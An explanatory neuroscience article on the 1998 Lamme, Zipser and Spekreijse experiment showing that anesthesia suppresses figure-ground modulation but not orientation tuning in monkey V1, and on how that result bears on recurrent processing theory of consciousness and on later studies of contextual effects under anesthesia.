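# Victor Lamme's finding that anesthesia suppresses figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex

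## The 1998 experiment

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. In *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (1998), neuroscientists Victor Lamme, Karl Zipser and Henk Spekreijse compared V1 activity in awake and anesthetized monkeys. In awake monkeys, V1 cells fired more when the part of the picture they responded to belonged to a figure than when it belonged to the background, even though that part looked the same in both cases. Anesthesia suppressed this difference but left intact the cells' sensitivity to simple features, such as the slant of a line or the direction of motion.

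Lamme later used the result as evidence that conscious vision needs more than signals passing forward from the eyes into the brain. The experiment tested only whether one kind of activity in a patch of cortex can occur without another.

### V1 and its connections

Signals from the eyes reach V1, at the back of the head, through a relay in the thalamus. Each V1 neuron has a receptive field, the small part of the visual scene in which a stimulus makes that neuron fire. These receptive fields typically measure about one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Neighboring neurons respond to neighboring parts of the scene.

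V1 neurons are also tuned, meaning they fire more for some features in the receptive field than for others. To measure this tuning, an experimenter shows bars at different angles and counts the neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another. A neuron tuned to vertical lines might fire rapidly for a vertical bar, less for a tilted one and barely at all for a horizontal one. Many V1 neurons are also tuned to one direction of motion.

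David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered orientation tuning around 1960, proposed that it arises when several cells at an earlier stage, with receptive fields lying in a row, all send signals to one V1 neuron. A bar lying along the row drives all the earlier cells, so the V1 neuron fires strongly, while a bar crossing the row drives only one or two. This scheme needs only feedforward processing, the passage of signals from the eyes through V1 to higher areas without return signals.

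The higher areas include V2 and V4, which lie further along the visual pathway, and MT, where many cells respond to motion. Feedback connections carry signals from higher areas back to lower ones, and horizontal connections link neurons within a single area. The exchange of signals through these connections is called recurrent processing. In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000), Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema analyzed how long cells in different areas take to respond to an image, and concluded that activity spreads rapidly to many visual areas in a "feedforward sweep". Horizontal and feedback connections then change how the cells respond.

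A late change in a V1 neuron's firing could come from a signal that has gone up to a higher area and returned, or from one that has traveled slowly across V1 through horizontal fibers. Feedback fibers conduct signals at about 3.5 meters per second, as fast as feedforward fibers. Horizontal fibers are about ten times slower, so a signal traveling through them needs nearly 30 milliseconds (ms) to cross one centimeter of cortex.

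### The texture display

The experiment used a kind of picture that Lamme had already shown to awake monkeys. For example, short line segments fill a screen and all lean to the left, except in one square patch, where they lean to the right. People immediately see a square lying on a background. Only the orientation of the lines sets the square apart, since it is no brighter than its surroundings and has no outline.

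A V1 neuron cannot detect that square from its own receptive field alone. A receptive field one degree wide in the middle of the square contains a few right-leaning segments, and it would contain the same segments if right-leaning segments filled the whole screen. To respond differently in the two cases, the neuron must receive signals about the rest of the picture from other neurons. Contextual modulation is a change in a neuron's response caused by what lies outside its receptive field. Figure-ground modulation is the kind in which the neuron fires more because its receptive field lies on a figure.

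To isolate the effect of context, an experimenter must keep the segments in the receptive field the same on every trial while changing the rest of the picture. In one display, right-leaning segments fill the receptive field and form part of a square on a background of left-leaning segments. In another, the same right-leaning segments fill it but belong to the background, and a square of left-leaning segments appears elsewhere on the screen. Any consistent difference in firing between the two displays must come from the context.

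Lamme reported the basic effect in *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex* (1995). Monkeys viewed screens filled either with line segments, where the figure differed from the background in orientation, or with moving random dots, where it differed in motion. Almost every cell responded significantly more strongly to texture that formed part of a figure.

For about the first 100 ms after the image appeared, the responses to figure and background were the same. They then diverged, with the response to the figure staying higher. V1 neurons begin to fire well before 100 ms, and they are already selective for orientation when they do. The early part of the response therefore depends on the line segments inside the receptive field, while the later part also depends on whether those segments belong to the figure or the background.

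Lamme then checked whether the cells were merely responding to the edge of the square. Many neurons inhibit their neighbors, and this lateral inhibition can produce stronger firing near a border without any representation of a figure. If a neuron is inhibited by nearby neurons tuned to the same orientation, the inhibition is strongest in the middle of a uniform texture, where all of those neighbors are active. Near a straight border, about half of the neighbors have the other orientation in their receptive fields, so the inhibition weakens and the neuron fires more. This should happen on both sides of the border, but Lamme found no enhancement outside the figure, even when the receptive field was close to the border. He concluded that lateral inhibition and similar edge-detecting mechanisms could not be the whole explanation for the enhanced responses inside the figure.

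In 1996, Zipser and colleagues tied the effect more closely to what an observer sees. They found larger responses for figures that differed from the background in color, brightness or disparity, the small mismatch between the two eyes' images that gives an impression of depth. In one set of displays, they used disparity to make the patch of texture over the receptive field seem either to float in front of a surrounding moat or to be part of a distant background behind a floating frame. Responses were larger when the patch looked like a figure. In another test, they showed each eye a texture square, but with opposite orientations in the two eyes. The images fused into a field of small crosses in which no square was visible, and figure-ground modulation disappeared, even though each eye had received a figure.

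Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse did their experiment because, if the modulation follows perception this closely, at least some of it should be missing in an animal that perceives nothing. They expected "some aspects" of contextual modulation to appear only in awake and perceiving animals. This prediction allows other aspects to survive anesthesia, and several do.

### Recording the same animals awake and anesthetized

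The three researchers recorded from V1 with implanted electrodes, which make it easier to compare two states of one animal because an experimenter can record from the same small region of cortex in different sessions. The electrodes picked up multi-unit activity, the pooled spikes of a group of nearby cells. Pooling gives a strong and stable signal, and because neighboring V1 cells tend to have similar receptive fields and tuning, the pooled signal can still show both.

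Pooling the responses could hide changes in individual cells. If anesthesia made some cells in the group fire more for figures and others fire less, the changes could cancel and the pooled signal would show no modulation. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the 1995 finding that almost every cell favored the figure makes it less likely. Strictly speaking, though, the experiment shows only that the modulation of the group disappeared.

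In the awake sessions, the monkeys kept their gaze fixed while viewing textured displays in which figures differed from the background in either orientation or motion. Fixation matters because the receptive fields of V1 neurons move with the eyes, so a shift in gaze may move them off the figure. As in the earlier work, the researchers kept the image inside the receptive field identical across trials and varied whether the field lay in the center of the figure, near its edge or on the background.

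The experimenter can plot how strongly cells fire at each of many positions, moment by moment, and so follow the figure as it emerges in V1. In awake monkeys, the extra activity arises first at the border between figure and background, then spreads inward until the whole figure stands out. Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse observed that this activity unfolded in space and time much as the perceived figure does.

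They then repeated the recordings with the animals under anesthesia. Anesthetics act on the brain differently, so a result under one drug may not hold under another. A single study may use more than one. In *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches by V4 neurons*, Yamane, Kodama and colleagues (2020) first anesthetized their monkeys with isoflurane, a gas, and then infused the opioid fentanyl for the recordings.

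Anesthetized monkeys cannot fixate, so Yamane and colleagues added a muscle relaxant, vecuronium bromide, to prevent eye movements. They also chose contact lenses that focused the images on the retina. Poor control of the eyes would be a particular worry with texture displays. Because texture covers the whole screen, a receptive field that has drifted a few degrees still contains line segments, and the neuron still responds to their orientation, but the field may no longer lie on the figure. Drift could in principle abolish figure-ground modulation and leave orientation tuning untouched, which is the pattern the 1998 experiment found. Recording at several positions offers some protection, since a steady shift of gaze would move the modulation to a different place on the map instead of erasing it. Slow wandering of the eyes during the session would be harder to detect, because it would blur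 the map.

The researchers reported that the figure-ground modulation was "selectively suppressed" under anesthesia, while tuning remained unaffected. Lamme has since gone further and described the modulation as fully absent.

### An example with invented numbers

A neuron can lose one kind of sensitivity and keep the other, even though both show up in the same spikes. The firing rates below are invented to illustrate this, and describe a group of cells tuned to right-leaning lines.

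| State and time after the image appears | Lines in the receptive field | Spikes per second on figure | Spikes per second on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, before 100 ms | Right-leaning | 80 | 80 |
| Awake, after 100 ms | Right-leaning | 60 | 40 |
| Awake, after 100 ms | Left-leaning | 15 | 10 |
| Anesthetized, after 100 ms | Right-leaning | 36 | 36 |
| Anesthetized, after 100 ms | Left-leaning | 9 | 9 |

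Figure-ground modulation appears as a difference between the two columns of rates within a row. In the awake animal, the cells at first fire equally for figure and background, but after 100 ms they fire 60 spikes for the figure and 40 for the background. Under anesthesia both rates are 36, so the modulation is absent.

Comparing right-leaning with left-leaning lines in the same column shows the cells' orientation tuning. On the background, the awake cells fire at 40 spikes per second for right-leaning lines and 10 for left-leaning ones, a ratio of four to one. Under anesthesia the rates are 36 and 9, the same ratio. Anyone reading the spikes under anesthesia could still tell the orientation of the lines, but could no longer tell whether they belonged to the square.

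The word "selectively" matters because a uniform weakening of the response cannot make the two rates equal. If anesthesia had halved every rate, the cells would have fired at 30 for the figure and 20 for the background. The difference would have shrunk from 20 spikes to 10, but the figure would still have produced one and a half times as much activity as the background. Anesthesia must therefore have affected the modulation in particular.

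A small effect could also disappear under anesthesia because responses vary more from trial to trial, however. If the awake rates had been 42 for the figure and 40 for the background, a little extra variability could hide the difference, while the fourfold difference between orientations would remain obvious. Loss of modulation is therefore most persuasive when the awake effect is large and the anesthetized responses are still strong and reliable. The intact tuning under anesthesia rules out the possibility that the cells had more or less stopped responding to the display.

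### The result and what the researchers inferred from it

Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse measured figure-ground modulation and receptive-field tuning in V1, in both awake and anesthetized animals. Anesthesia suppressed the modulation but not the tuning. They inferred that the modulation is "functionally distinct" from the properties of the receptive field, and that V1 has different regimes of activity "mediated by separate mechanisms".

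The inference that tuning and figure-ground modulation have separate mechanisms is reasonable, but the anesthesia data alone do not prove it. When a treatment removes one ability and spares another, the two may have separate mechanisms, or they may share one that fails at the harder task first. Researchers who study brain damage usually also look for the opposite case, in which the second ability fails and the first survives. That case would be difficult to produce here because figure-ground modulation consists of extra spikes on top of a tuned response. The awake recordings provide better support. Tuning is present from the start of the response, while modulation appears only at around 100 ms, a gap that is hard to explain if a single process produces both.

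In their abstract, the three researchers did not say which mechanism anesthesia had disabled. They did not mention feedback connections or consciousness, though they came close to the latter with the phrase "awake and perceiving animals". Feedback from higher areas is an obvious candidate, because a V1 neuron would need information about much of the picture. Horizontal connections within V1 are another, as are the systems deep in the brain that regulate arousal, which send fibers throughout the cortex and become less active under general anesthesia. Comparing awake and anesthetized monkeys cannot separate these candidates, because anesthesia changes all of them at once. An anesthetized monkey also is no longer attending to the screen or working to hold its gaze, and the drug in its bloodstream acts directly on neurons in V1 and elsewhere.

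The cells' normal tuning under anesthesia is also puzzling. In their later paper, Lamme and Roelfsema held that horizontal and feedback connections cause "dynamic changes in tuning", so that a cell's preferences can shift during a response. If so, a drug that silenced all recurrent processing should have disturbed tuning late in the response, along with figure-ground modulation. Perhaps the measurements were too coarse to detect such shifts, or perhaps the anesthetic left some recurrent connections working.

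## How Lamme used the result to explain consciousness

In their 1998 paper, Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse discussed only how V1 works. Lamme then proposed a theory of consciousness in *Neural Mechanisms of Visual Awareness* (2000). He argued that feedforward activity cannot produce visual awareness by itself, whichever brain area it reaches, and that awareness also requires recurrent processing through horizontal and feedback connections. This claim is the core of what researchers now call recurrent processing theory.

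Lamme subtitled the paper "a linking proposition", meaning a claim that ties a mental state to a process in the brain. Here the mental state was the experience of seeing, which he distinguished from attention and decision-making. On this view, a person might experience a red square without attending to it or deciding to do anything about it.

### Where the anesthesia study appears in his work

Lamme cited the anesthesia study in the 2000 paper but not in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), where he relied mostly on studies of awake people and monkeys. Some of them failed to see an image because another image followed it, some had brain damage, and some were attending to something else. He mentioned anesthesia there only to suggest that, if recurrent processing is a reliable sign of consciousness, researchers could measure it to find out whether consciousness is present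 in coma, under anesthesia or in animals.

In *How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness* (2010), Lamme argued that the feedforward sweep extracts features and categorizes them without consciousness, and that recurrent connections organize those features into a conscious percept.

The anesthesia study became prominent in *The Crack of Dawn* (2015), where Lamme cited it, along with two older studies from other laboratories, to show that neurons are about as selective under anesthesia as in the awake state. He also cited it to show that figure-ground modulation disappears under anesthesia. He returned to the study in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (2020), where he sorted vision into four stages, from fully invisible to clearly seen, and assumed that anesthesia puts every stimulus in the lowest stage.

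### The argument from anesthesia

In *The Crack of Dawn*, Lamme begins with cases that nobody disputes. He compares this to deciding whether a dolphin is a fish. Zoologists compare undisputed mammals, such as dogs, with undisputed fish, such as tuna, and find that the important differences are in breathing and reproduction, so the dolphin's swimming does not count. For vision, the undisputed conscious cases include an awake person describing the face in front of them. The undisputed unconscious cases are dreamless sleep, anesthesia and stimuli that an experimenter has made completely invisible. A visual function that works in both kinds of case cannot be what makes vision conscious, but one that works only in the conscious cases could be.

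Applied to the 1998 experiment, the argument runs as follows:

1. An anesthetized monkey has no conscious vision.
2. Its V1 neurons keep their tuning, which feedforward processing produces.
3. Feedforward processing is therefore not enough for conscious vision.
4. The same neurons lose their figure-ground modulation, which depends on recurrent processing.
5. Recurrent processing is therefore a candidate for what conscious vision needs.

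Lamme's theory holds that recurrent processing is necessary for conscious vision. In his later work, he holds that it may also be sufficient.

The experiment did not test whether the deeply anesthetized monkey saw anything, and the monkey could not report it, though most people would accept that it saw nothing. If everyone can agree beforehand that the monkey is unconscious, the loss of modulation is evidence for Lamme's theory. But Lamme suggested in 2006 that researchers need the theory to tell them whether the monkey is conscious, and in that case the same recordings cannot also support the theory.

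Lamme argues that feedforward processing is not enough for consciousness because it can remain intact under anesthesia, when consciousness is absent. However, the 1998 recordings came only from V1, so they do not show that the whole feedforward sweep was intact. To support that point, Lamme relies on other evidence that cells in higher areas still respond selectively to complex shapes and even faces under anesthesia.

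The argument has another gap. In *A new low*, a modern statement of the theory, the philosopher Benjamin Kozuch defends the view that recurrent processing within the visual cortex is sufficient for visual consciousness, provided that certain "background conditions" hold. These probably include activity in the brainstem, which helps keep the brain awake. Without this proviso, any recurrent activity in an unconscious brain would refute the theory. But someone who thinks that feedforward processing produces consciousness can add the same proviso. The anesthesia result does not rule out the possibility that the monkey had the right processing but lacked the background conditions.

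The result does not show that losing recurrent processing made the monkey unconscious. The loss of arousal or attention might by itself weaken the figure-ground modulation, or the drug might remove consciousness and the modulation through separate mechanisms. Lamme accepts the general point in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, where he wrote that researchers would like to find processes that are necessary and sufficient for consciousness, but in practice mostly find correlations.

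The result provides even less evidence about whether recurrent processing is sufficient for conscious vision. Testing that requires cases in which recurrent processing is present, to see whether conscious vision always accompanies it, but the anesthetized monkeys had neither.

A more direct approach is to interfere with V1 in someone who is awake. Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh published such an experiment in 2001, and Kozuch calls it the theory's "flagship study". They used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse through the scalp briefly disturbs the cortex beneath. A pulse over the motion area MT usually makes people see a small moving flash. When a second pulse suppressed V1 about 25 ms later, people did not see the flash. The timing suggests that MT must send a signal back to V1 before the person sees anything. Because the participants were awake, a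 general loss of arousal cannot explain the result. However, V1 might matter because of its own activity rather than as part of a feedback loop.

### Which connections carry the modulation

Lamme's argument also requires that figure-ground modulation depends on recurrent connections. The modulation's late arrival, which first led researchers to suspect feedback from higher areas, is weak evidence for that feedback. In *The Crack of Dawn*, Lamme estimated that information must cross about 20 millimeters of human visual cortex before a neuron can register whether its receptive field lies on a figure four degrees wide. At the speeds given earlier, this would take nearly 60 ms through horizontal fibers, but less than 6 ms through fibers as fast as the feedback ones. Signals that go up to higher areas and back are delayed by about 10 ms at each level, so they can also arrive late.

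Disabling individual areas has given mixed results. Jean-Michel Hupé and colleagues chemically silenced a small part of V2 and found no change in V1's responses to context over short and medium distances. When they cooled MT, figure-ground signals in V1, V2 and V3 did change. But the change came early in the response, and the figures in that experiment stood out more by contrast than by texture, so Lamme doubts that the change involved the same late signal.

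Lamme and his colleagues removed far more tissue, suctioning out all or part of the areas that form a belt around V1 and V2, including V3, V4 and MT. Afterward, V1 still showed the early signal at the figure's boundary, but the later signal at the figure's center was gone. Lamme concluded that V1 can mark the boundary through its own horizontal connections, or by exchanging signals with V2, but needs the higher areas to mark the whole surface as a figure. Roelfsema and colleagues later built a network model that works this way, with horizontal inhibition producing the boundary signal and excitatory feedback producing the signal across the rest of the figure.

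This is good evidence that the center signal involves feedback, because the operation had removed the tissue that would have sent that feedback. It also makes the anesthesia study harder to interpret. If anesthesia only cut off feedback from these higher areas, it should have left the boundary signal in place, as the operation did. If the boundary signal disappeared too, as Lamme's phrase "fully absent" suggests, the drug must also have affected connections within V1 or between V1 and V2.

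The operation shows where part of the modulation comes from, but not whether an animal without the modulation can see the figure. It therefore cannot settle what the modulation has to do with consciousness.

### Figures that awake animals do not see

Lamme has doubts about anesthesia as a test. In *The Crack of Dawn*, he calls anesthesia and dreamless sleep good candidates for undisputed unconsciousness, but "not very useful ones". Visual stimuli are difficult to present to an anesthetized subject, and researchers can only find out what the brain still processes by measuring brain signals.

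Lamme prefers backward masking, in which a second image follows the first so quickly that the viewer never sees the first. The viewer is awake, looking at the right place and ready to respond, so Lamme argues that poor attention or memory cannot explain why they fail to detect the first image.

In 2002 he and his colleagues published a masking experiment with the texture squares. A square appeared to the left or right of the point where a monkey was looking, and the monkey had to shift its gaze to the square. A mask made of randomly placed texture squares then replaced the picture. When the mask followed the figure by about 50 ms or less, the monkeys chose the correct side no more often than chance, and V1 showed no figure-ground modulation. With longer gaps, their performance quickly approached its maximum and the modulation returned. Even at the short gaps, V1 neurons responded vigorously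 and remained selective for line orientation.

Masking produced the same pattern as in the anesthetized monkeys, but without a drug or a loss of arousal. It therefore answers the objection that feedforward processing would have been enough for consciousness in an awake brain. But masking has its own problem, because the mask also changes what the neurons are responding to. After a gap of 50 ms, signals from the mask would reach V1 at about the time modulation normally begins. Kozuch notes that some researchers explain masking without recurrent loops, by proposing that neurons responding to the mask inhibit those responding to the first image.

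In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, Lamme also considered that long-lasting activity in higher areas might produce the experience, and that the signals returning to V1 might be incidental. Recurrent processing always goes together with longer activity in higher areas, and a masked face is more visible the longer face-selective cells fire. He proposed using TMS to interrupt feedback to V1 while recording from face-selective cells. If those cells kept firing and the person still saw the face, recurrent processing with V1 would not be necessary for the experience.

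Johannes Fahrenfort, Lamme and colleagues avoided the late-arriving mask in a 2012 experiment with people. They showed each eye a face made of line segments. In one condition, opposite orientations in the two eyes hid the face, as they had hidden the square in the 1996 experiment by Zipser and colleagues. In another, the face stayed visible when the two eyes' images combined. Activity in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, distinguished faces from other stimuli equally well in both conditions, but this region interacted strongly with earlier visual areas only when the faces were visible. The researchers inferred these interactions from activity that rose and fell together across the areas, which is less direct evidence of recurrent processing than the effect of removing the tissue that sends the signals.

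In a further experiment, published in 2001, Hans Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme compared trials in which monkeys were shown the same picture but responded differently. They trained the monkeys to look toward a texture figure whenever one appeared. On 20% of trials, called "catch trials", there was no figure and the monkeys had to keep their gaze still, which gave them a way to report that they had seen nothing. The monkeys also kept still on about 8% of the trials that did contain a figure, as if they had missed it. V1 showed figure-ground modulation when the monkeys responded to the figure and none when they missed it.

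Lamme considers this perhaps the most direct link between modulation and consciousness, since neither a drug nor a mask can explain the difference between seen and missed figures. But later analyses found that before the missed figures appeared, V1's spontaneous activity was already somewhat lower and its neurons fired slightly less in step with one another. A brief lapse in alertness could cause these differences, the missing modulation, and the missed figure. If so, this experiment has a mild form of the problem that affects the anesthesia experiment.

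A miss also may not mean that the monkey saw nothing. Lamme warns in a footnote that some subjects are "shy" and tend to answer "not seen" when they are unsure. He therefore rejects masking studies that use a partly effective mask and then select the trials on which people said they saw nothing. Supèr and colleagues selected missed trials in much the same way. The catch trials help by measuring how often a monkey responds when nothing is there, but they do not prove that the animal saw nothing on each missed trial.

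### Modulation without a report

The same monkeys provided an apparent counterexample to the theory. When the researchers increased the number of catch trials, the monkeys raised their decision criterion, responding only when they had stronger evidence of a figure. They then sometimes failed to report a figure even though V1 showed the modulation.

If a failure to report means that the monkey did not see the figure, then recurrent processing is not sufficient for conscious vision. Lamme replies in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* that the extra catch trials changed the monkey's decision but may not have changed its experience, so it could have seen the figure without reporting it.

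He gives a similar reply about inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected while attending to something else. Steven Scholte and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of letters and report white vowels. Texture squares sometimes appeared around the letters, and afterward half the participants said they had not seen any. Brain recordings still showed signs of recurrent processing in these participants' visual areas. Lamme argues that they may have seen the squares and then forgotten them.

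Both replies are possible, but they make the theory harder to test. If a monkey does not look toward the figure, it counts as not having seen it when modulation is absent, and as perhaps having seen it when modulation is present. The behavior is the same in both cases, so its interpretation depends on the recording from V1. Raising the criterion gives an independent reason to distrust the monkey's failure to respond, but no reason to think that the monkey saw the figure.

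Lamme argues that behavior should not always be the deciding evidence about consciousness. Reports depend on attention, memory and, in people, language, so a missing report may reflect a failure of one of these. He proposes to give neural evidence equal weight, and even to define consciousness as recurrent processing. He chooses this process over others partly because masked stimuli can activate areas at the front of the brain without anyone seeing them, so activity there is not enough for consciousness. Another reason is that recurrent processing keeps connected neurons active at the same time, which strengthens the connections between them and allows learning. He presents the definition as an example of the approach he recommends, without insisting that it is correct.

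*Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* objects that it is unclear whether recurrent processing is sufficient for experience, although there is strong evidence that it may be necessary. If recurrent processing is the only evidence of an unreported experience, it is hard to see how anyone could test the theory. Lamme does offer one prediction, based on the fact that the color a person sees depends on the surrounding scene as well as on the wavelength of the light. He expects people to learn about the color and not the wavelength, even when they cannot report what they have learned. A positive result would support the link between recurrent processing and learning, but someone could still doubt that the people experienced the color.

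## Visual context effects that survive anesthesia

Other researchers have recorded several kinds of contextual modulation that persist under anesthesia. By Lamme's reasoning, none of these can be what makes vision conscious, but a few resemble the figure-ground modulation that he thinks anesthesia abolishes.

### A line that stands out

A year after the anesthesia study, Nothdurft, Gallant and Van Essen (1999), in *Response modulation by texture surround in primate area V1*, reported recordings from 146 V1 cells in macaques under the opioid sufentanil. Their display was simpler than a texture square: a single line over the center of the receptive field, shown alone or among many similar lines. The surrounding lines were either parallel to the central line or at right angles to it. The right-angle arrangement makes the central line "pop out" for a human observer.

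Surrounding lines of either kind weakened the response to the central line by 42% on average. Matching lines usually weakened it slightly more, so on average the cells fired more for a line that stood out. Thirty-five cells (24%) responded clearly more to the line that stood out, while 18 (12%) responded more to the uniform texture. Another 59 responded equally weakly to both textures, and the surround had no significant effect on the remaining 34. In Lamme's 1995 recordings from awake monkeys, by contrast, almost every cell responded more to the figure.

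Both effects also began earlier than figure-ground modulation, which takes about 100 ms to appear in awake monkeys. The general weakening began about when the cells started to fire, and the difference between the two textures appeared 60–70 ms after the picture did, or 15–20 ms after the start of the response. Lateral inhibition could explain such an early difference, since it would let V1 pick out the odd line by comparing it with the lines next to it, without registering any larger figure.

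Lamme accepts this result but argues that the contextual effects that survive anesthesia are mostly short-range, reaching barely or not at all beyond the receptive field. He thinks effects that span longer distances, or that reflect how the whole scene is organized, appear only in awake monkeys. The pop-out experiment fits this division, since the lines that mattered could have been right beside the receptive field. Testing the division requires a display that stays the same for some distance around the receptive field and changes only further out.

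### Which side of the edge the object is on

Many neurons in early visual areas are sensitive to border ownership, which is the side of an edge that the object is on. Suppose a neuron's receptive field lies on a vertical edge, with black to the left and white to the right. The edge could be the right side of a black square on a white screen, or the left side of a white square on a black screen. A neuron sensitive to border ownership fires more in one of these cases than in the other, although the edge itself looks the same.

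Until recently nobody knew whether this sensitivity survived anesthesia. Zhu, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow*, looked for it in two macaques under isoflurane and nitrous oxide. They inserted thin probes with 384 recording contacts almost straight down through the cortex. In each of four insertions, they recorded well over a hundred neurons at different depths, with largely overlapping receptive fields. The animals had never seen the displays or taken part in an experiment while awake, so training cannot explain the result.

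The squares measured eight degrees on each side, and the receptive fields were typically half a degree to one degree across. In both versions of the example above, the eight degrees to the left of the edge are black and the eight degrees to the right are white, along the full height of the square. The two pictures therefore match throughout a region 16 degrees wide and 8 degrees high. For a receptive field halfway up the edge, the nearest difference is about four degrees away. The relevant distance is shorter in many figure-ground displays. In a texture square four degrees wide, the size Lamme used when he estimated how far signals must travel, a receptive field at the center is two degrees from the border.

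Of the 621 neurons tested, 133 (21.4%) responded differently depending on which side the square was on. Zhu and colleagues describe this proportion as consistent with earlier results from awake monkeys. About 31 neurons (5%) would pass their statistical threshold by chance, far fewer than the 133 that did. The proportion varied from 28% in the first insertion to 8% in the last. Better evidence that the effect is real is that neurons at different depths within each insertion tended to prefer the same side, whereas false positives should be split about evenly between the two.

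Overall brightness is a possible confound, because a black square on a white screen is much brighter than a white square on a black one. The researchers therefore also showed each edge with black and white swapped, and averaged the two when calculating the strength of the effect. Most of the 133 neurons also responded differently depending on which side of the edge was darker. Only 37, or 6% of all those tested, signaled the object's side without also being sensitive to the contrast.

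The survival of border-ownership signals under anesthesia is hard to reconcile with Lamme's answer. These signals depend on parts of the picture several receptive-field widths away, and they concern the arrangement of object and background, the kind of information he expected to find only in awake animals. A defender of his view could still say that border ownership is a simple preliminary to seeing a figure. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it may reflect automatic grouping, which marks out "proto-objects" before attention or recognition. But that defense would give up the claim that the effects that survive anesthesia differ in range from those that do not.

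### Why border ownership might survive when figure-ground modulation does not

Zhu and colleagues do not dispute the 1998 finding, but they suggest that the two effects may depend on different circuits, partly because they arise at different times. In earlier studies, border ownership appeared about 10–35 ms after a neuron began responding, while the extra firing at the center of a figure appeared after about 55 ms. The effects also involve different parts of the image. A border-ownership neuron has its receptive field on the edge, whereas the center of a texture figure has to be "filled in" after V1 detects the boundary, and anesthesia might interrupt any of the steps involved.

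The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it in their recordings under isoflurane. They measured border ownership by averaging each neuron's firing from 50 to 500 ms after the picture appeared, which mixes early and late activity. They did not determine when the effect began in these animals or use a texture figure to check that the late signal was missing.

They looked for the source of the effect by examining which neurons tended to fire first. Signals from the eyes enter V1 mainly through its middle layer, while feedback and horizontal connections mostly end in the layers above and below. Neurons in the upper and lower layers tended to fire later, relative to those in the middle, when a small striped patch covered the receptive fields than when the large squares were on the screen. Border ownership was also stronger in pairs where the neuron in the upper or lower layer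 tended to fire first. The relationship was weak, though. A statistical model that included this timing, the layers involved and the recording session explained only 11% of the variation in border ownership between pairs.

The researchers think feedback is the more likely source, because horizontal fibers seem too slow to produce such an early effect over such distances. Correlated spikes cannot prove this, and other scientists have built models in which border ownership arises from feedforward or horizontal connections. If feedback is responsible, at least some feedback to V1 still carries information about objects in an anesthetized monkey.

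An older experiment supports that possibility more directly. In 1998, Jean-Michel Hupé and colleagues temporarily silenced area MT in anesthetized macaques by cooling it. Neurons in V1, V2 and V3 then responded less to an object moving through the receptive field, and a moving background suppressed them less. The effect was largest when the object was hard to distinguish from the background. Lamme's objections about timing and contrast still apply, but because silencing MT changed responses in these lower areas, the experiment shows that feedback that helps to separate figure from background can work in an anesthetized monkey.

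Kozuch's background conditions are meant to handle cases in which feedback works in an unconscious animal. Lamme could adopt the same conditions, or he could say that only some recurrent processing is sufficient for consciousness, perhaps the later exchanges that mark a whole surface as a figure.

### Texture figures under thiopental

Zarella and Ts'o (2017), in *Contextual modulation revealed by optical imaging exhibits figural asymmetry*, used the displays closest to those of the 1998 experiment. They anesthetized five macaques with thiopental, a barbiturate, and showed them a roughly two-degree-wide patch of moving stripes on a background of stripes that differed in either orientation or direction of motion. For comparison, they also showed a field of uniform stripes with no figure.

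They shone light on the exposed cortex and photographed the reflection, instead of recording spikes. Active cortex changes the amount and oxygenation of nearby blood, which changes how much light the surface reflects. For each point in the image, they calculated how reliably the signal's strength distinguished the figure display from the uniform one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

The figure produced a stronger signal than the uniform field in the part of V1 that represented the patch. The two displays produced indistinguishable signals in the part that represented the background. V2 showed the same pattern. The stronger signal extended over more than two of V1's repeating units, far enough to include neurons whose receptive fields lay entirely inside the patch. Zarella and Ts'o therefore argue that it was not just a response to the edge. They also mapped receptive fields before and after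 each session to check that the eyes had not drifted.

This seems to contradict the 1998 result because V1 favored a figure in an anesthetized monkey, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the patch was so small that its center was only about one degree from the border, so short-range inhibition might account for much of the effect. Second, the method is too slow to distinguish an early response near the boundary from a late one across the whole figure. The signal took about a second to emerge, and each image collected light for about a third of a second.

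Zarella and Ts'o note that the optical signal, a change in reflected light, tends to follow the signals neurons receive more closely than the spikes they send. A figure could therefore increase the input to V1 under anesthesia, and so change the optical signal, without making V1 neurons fire more. In that case, the results of both experiments would be correct. However, their own spike recordings showed an effect in the same direction as the optical one, so the two measures may have agreed here.

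### Effects in V4 and between the two eyes

Yamane and colleagues found figure-ground signals under fentanyl in V4, which is further along the visual pathway. They showed the monkeys small pieces of natural scenes, each with a contour through the middle, and versions with one side filled in black and the other in white. Of the 793 neurons that responded, 193 (24%) fired differently depending on whether their receptive field was centered on the figure or the ground. About a quarter of those 193 fired more for the ground.

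Individually, these neurons identified the figure correctly in only 55–62% of cases. A computer program that combined the responses of 50 of them, and compared each picture with its mirror image, was right about 85% of the time. The difference between figure and ground also emerged early, about 27 ms after the neurons began to respond. But the researchers had chosen pieces of scenery that left out most of the wider context. The sensitivity that survived anesthesia was to local clues, such as which way a contour curves, and Lamme's position allows for that.

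Two other studies looked at competition between the eyes. If a person is looking at one image with the left eye and a different image is flashed to the right eye, the person stops seeing the first image, even though it is still there. In *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014) used this effect in macaques. They compared trials that ended with the same two images in front of the eyes but differed in which one appeared first, so an awake viewer would end up seeing a different image.

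Under isoflurane and fentanyl, 20 of the 31 responsive recording sites in V1 distinguished between such trials, compared with 88 of 364 in awake monkeys. The effect was about the same size in both states, at 28% and 25% of the change caused by actually swapping the images. The proportions are hard to compare because the awake and anesthetized monkeys were different animals and saw different kinds of images. But V1 activity that usually accompanies an image disappearing from view was present in animals that presumably saw nothing. A match between V1 activity and perception in awake animals is therefore weak evidence that the activity is closely related to consciousness.

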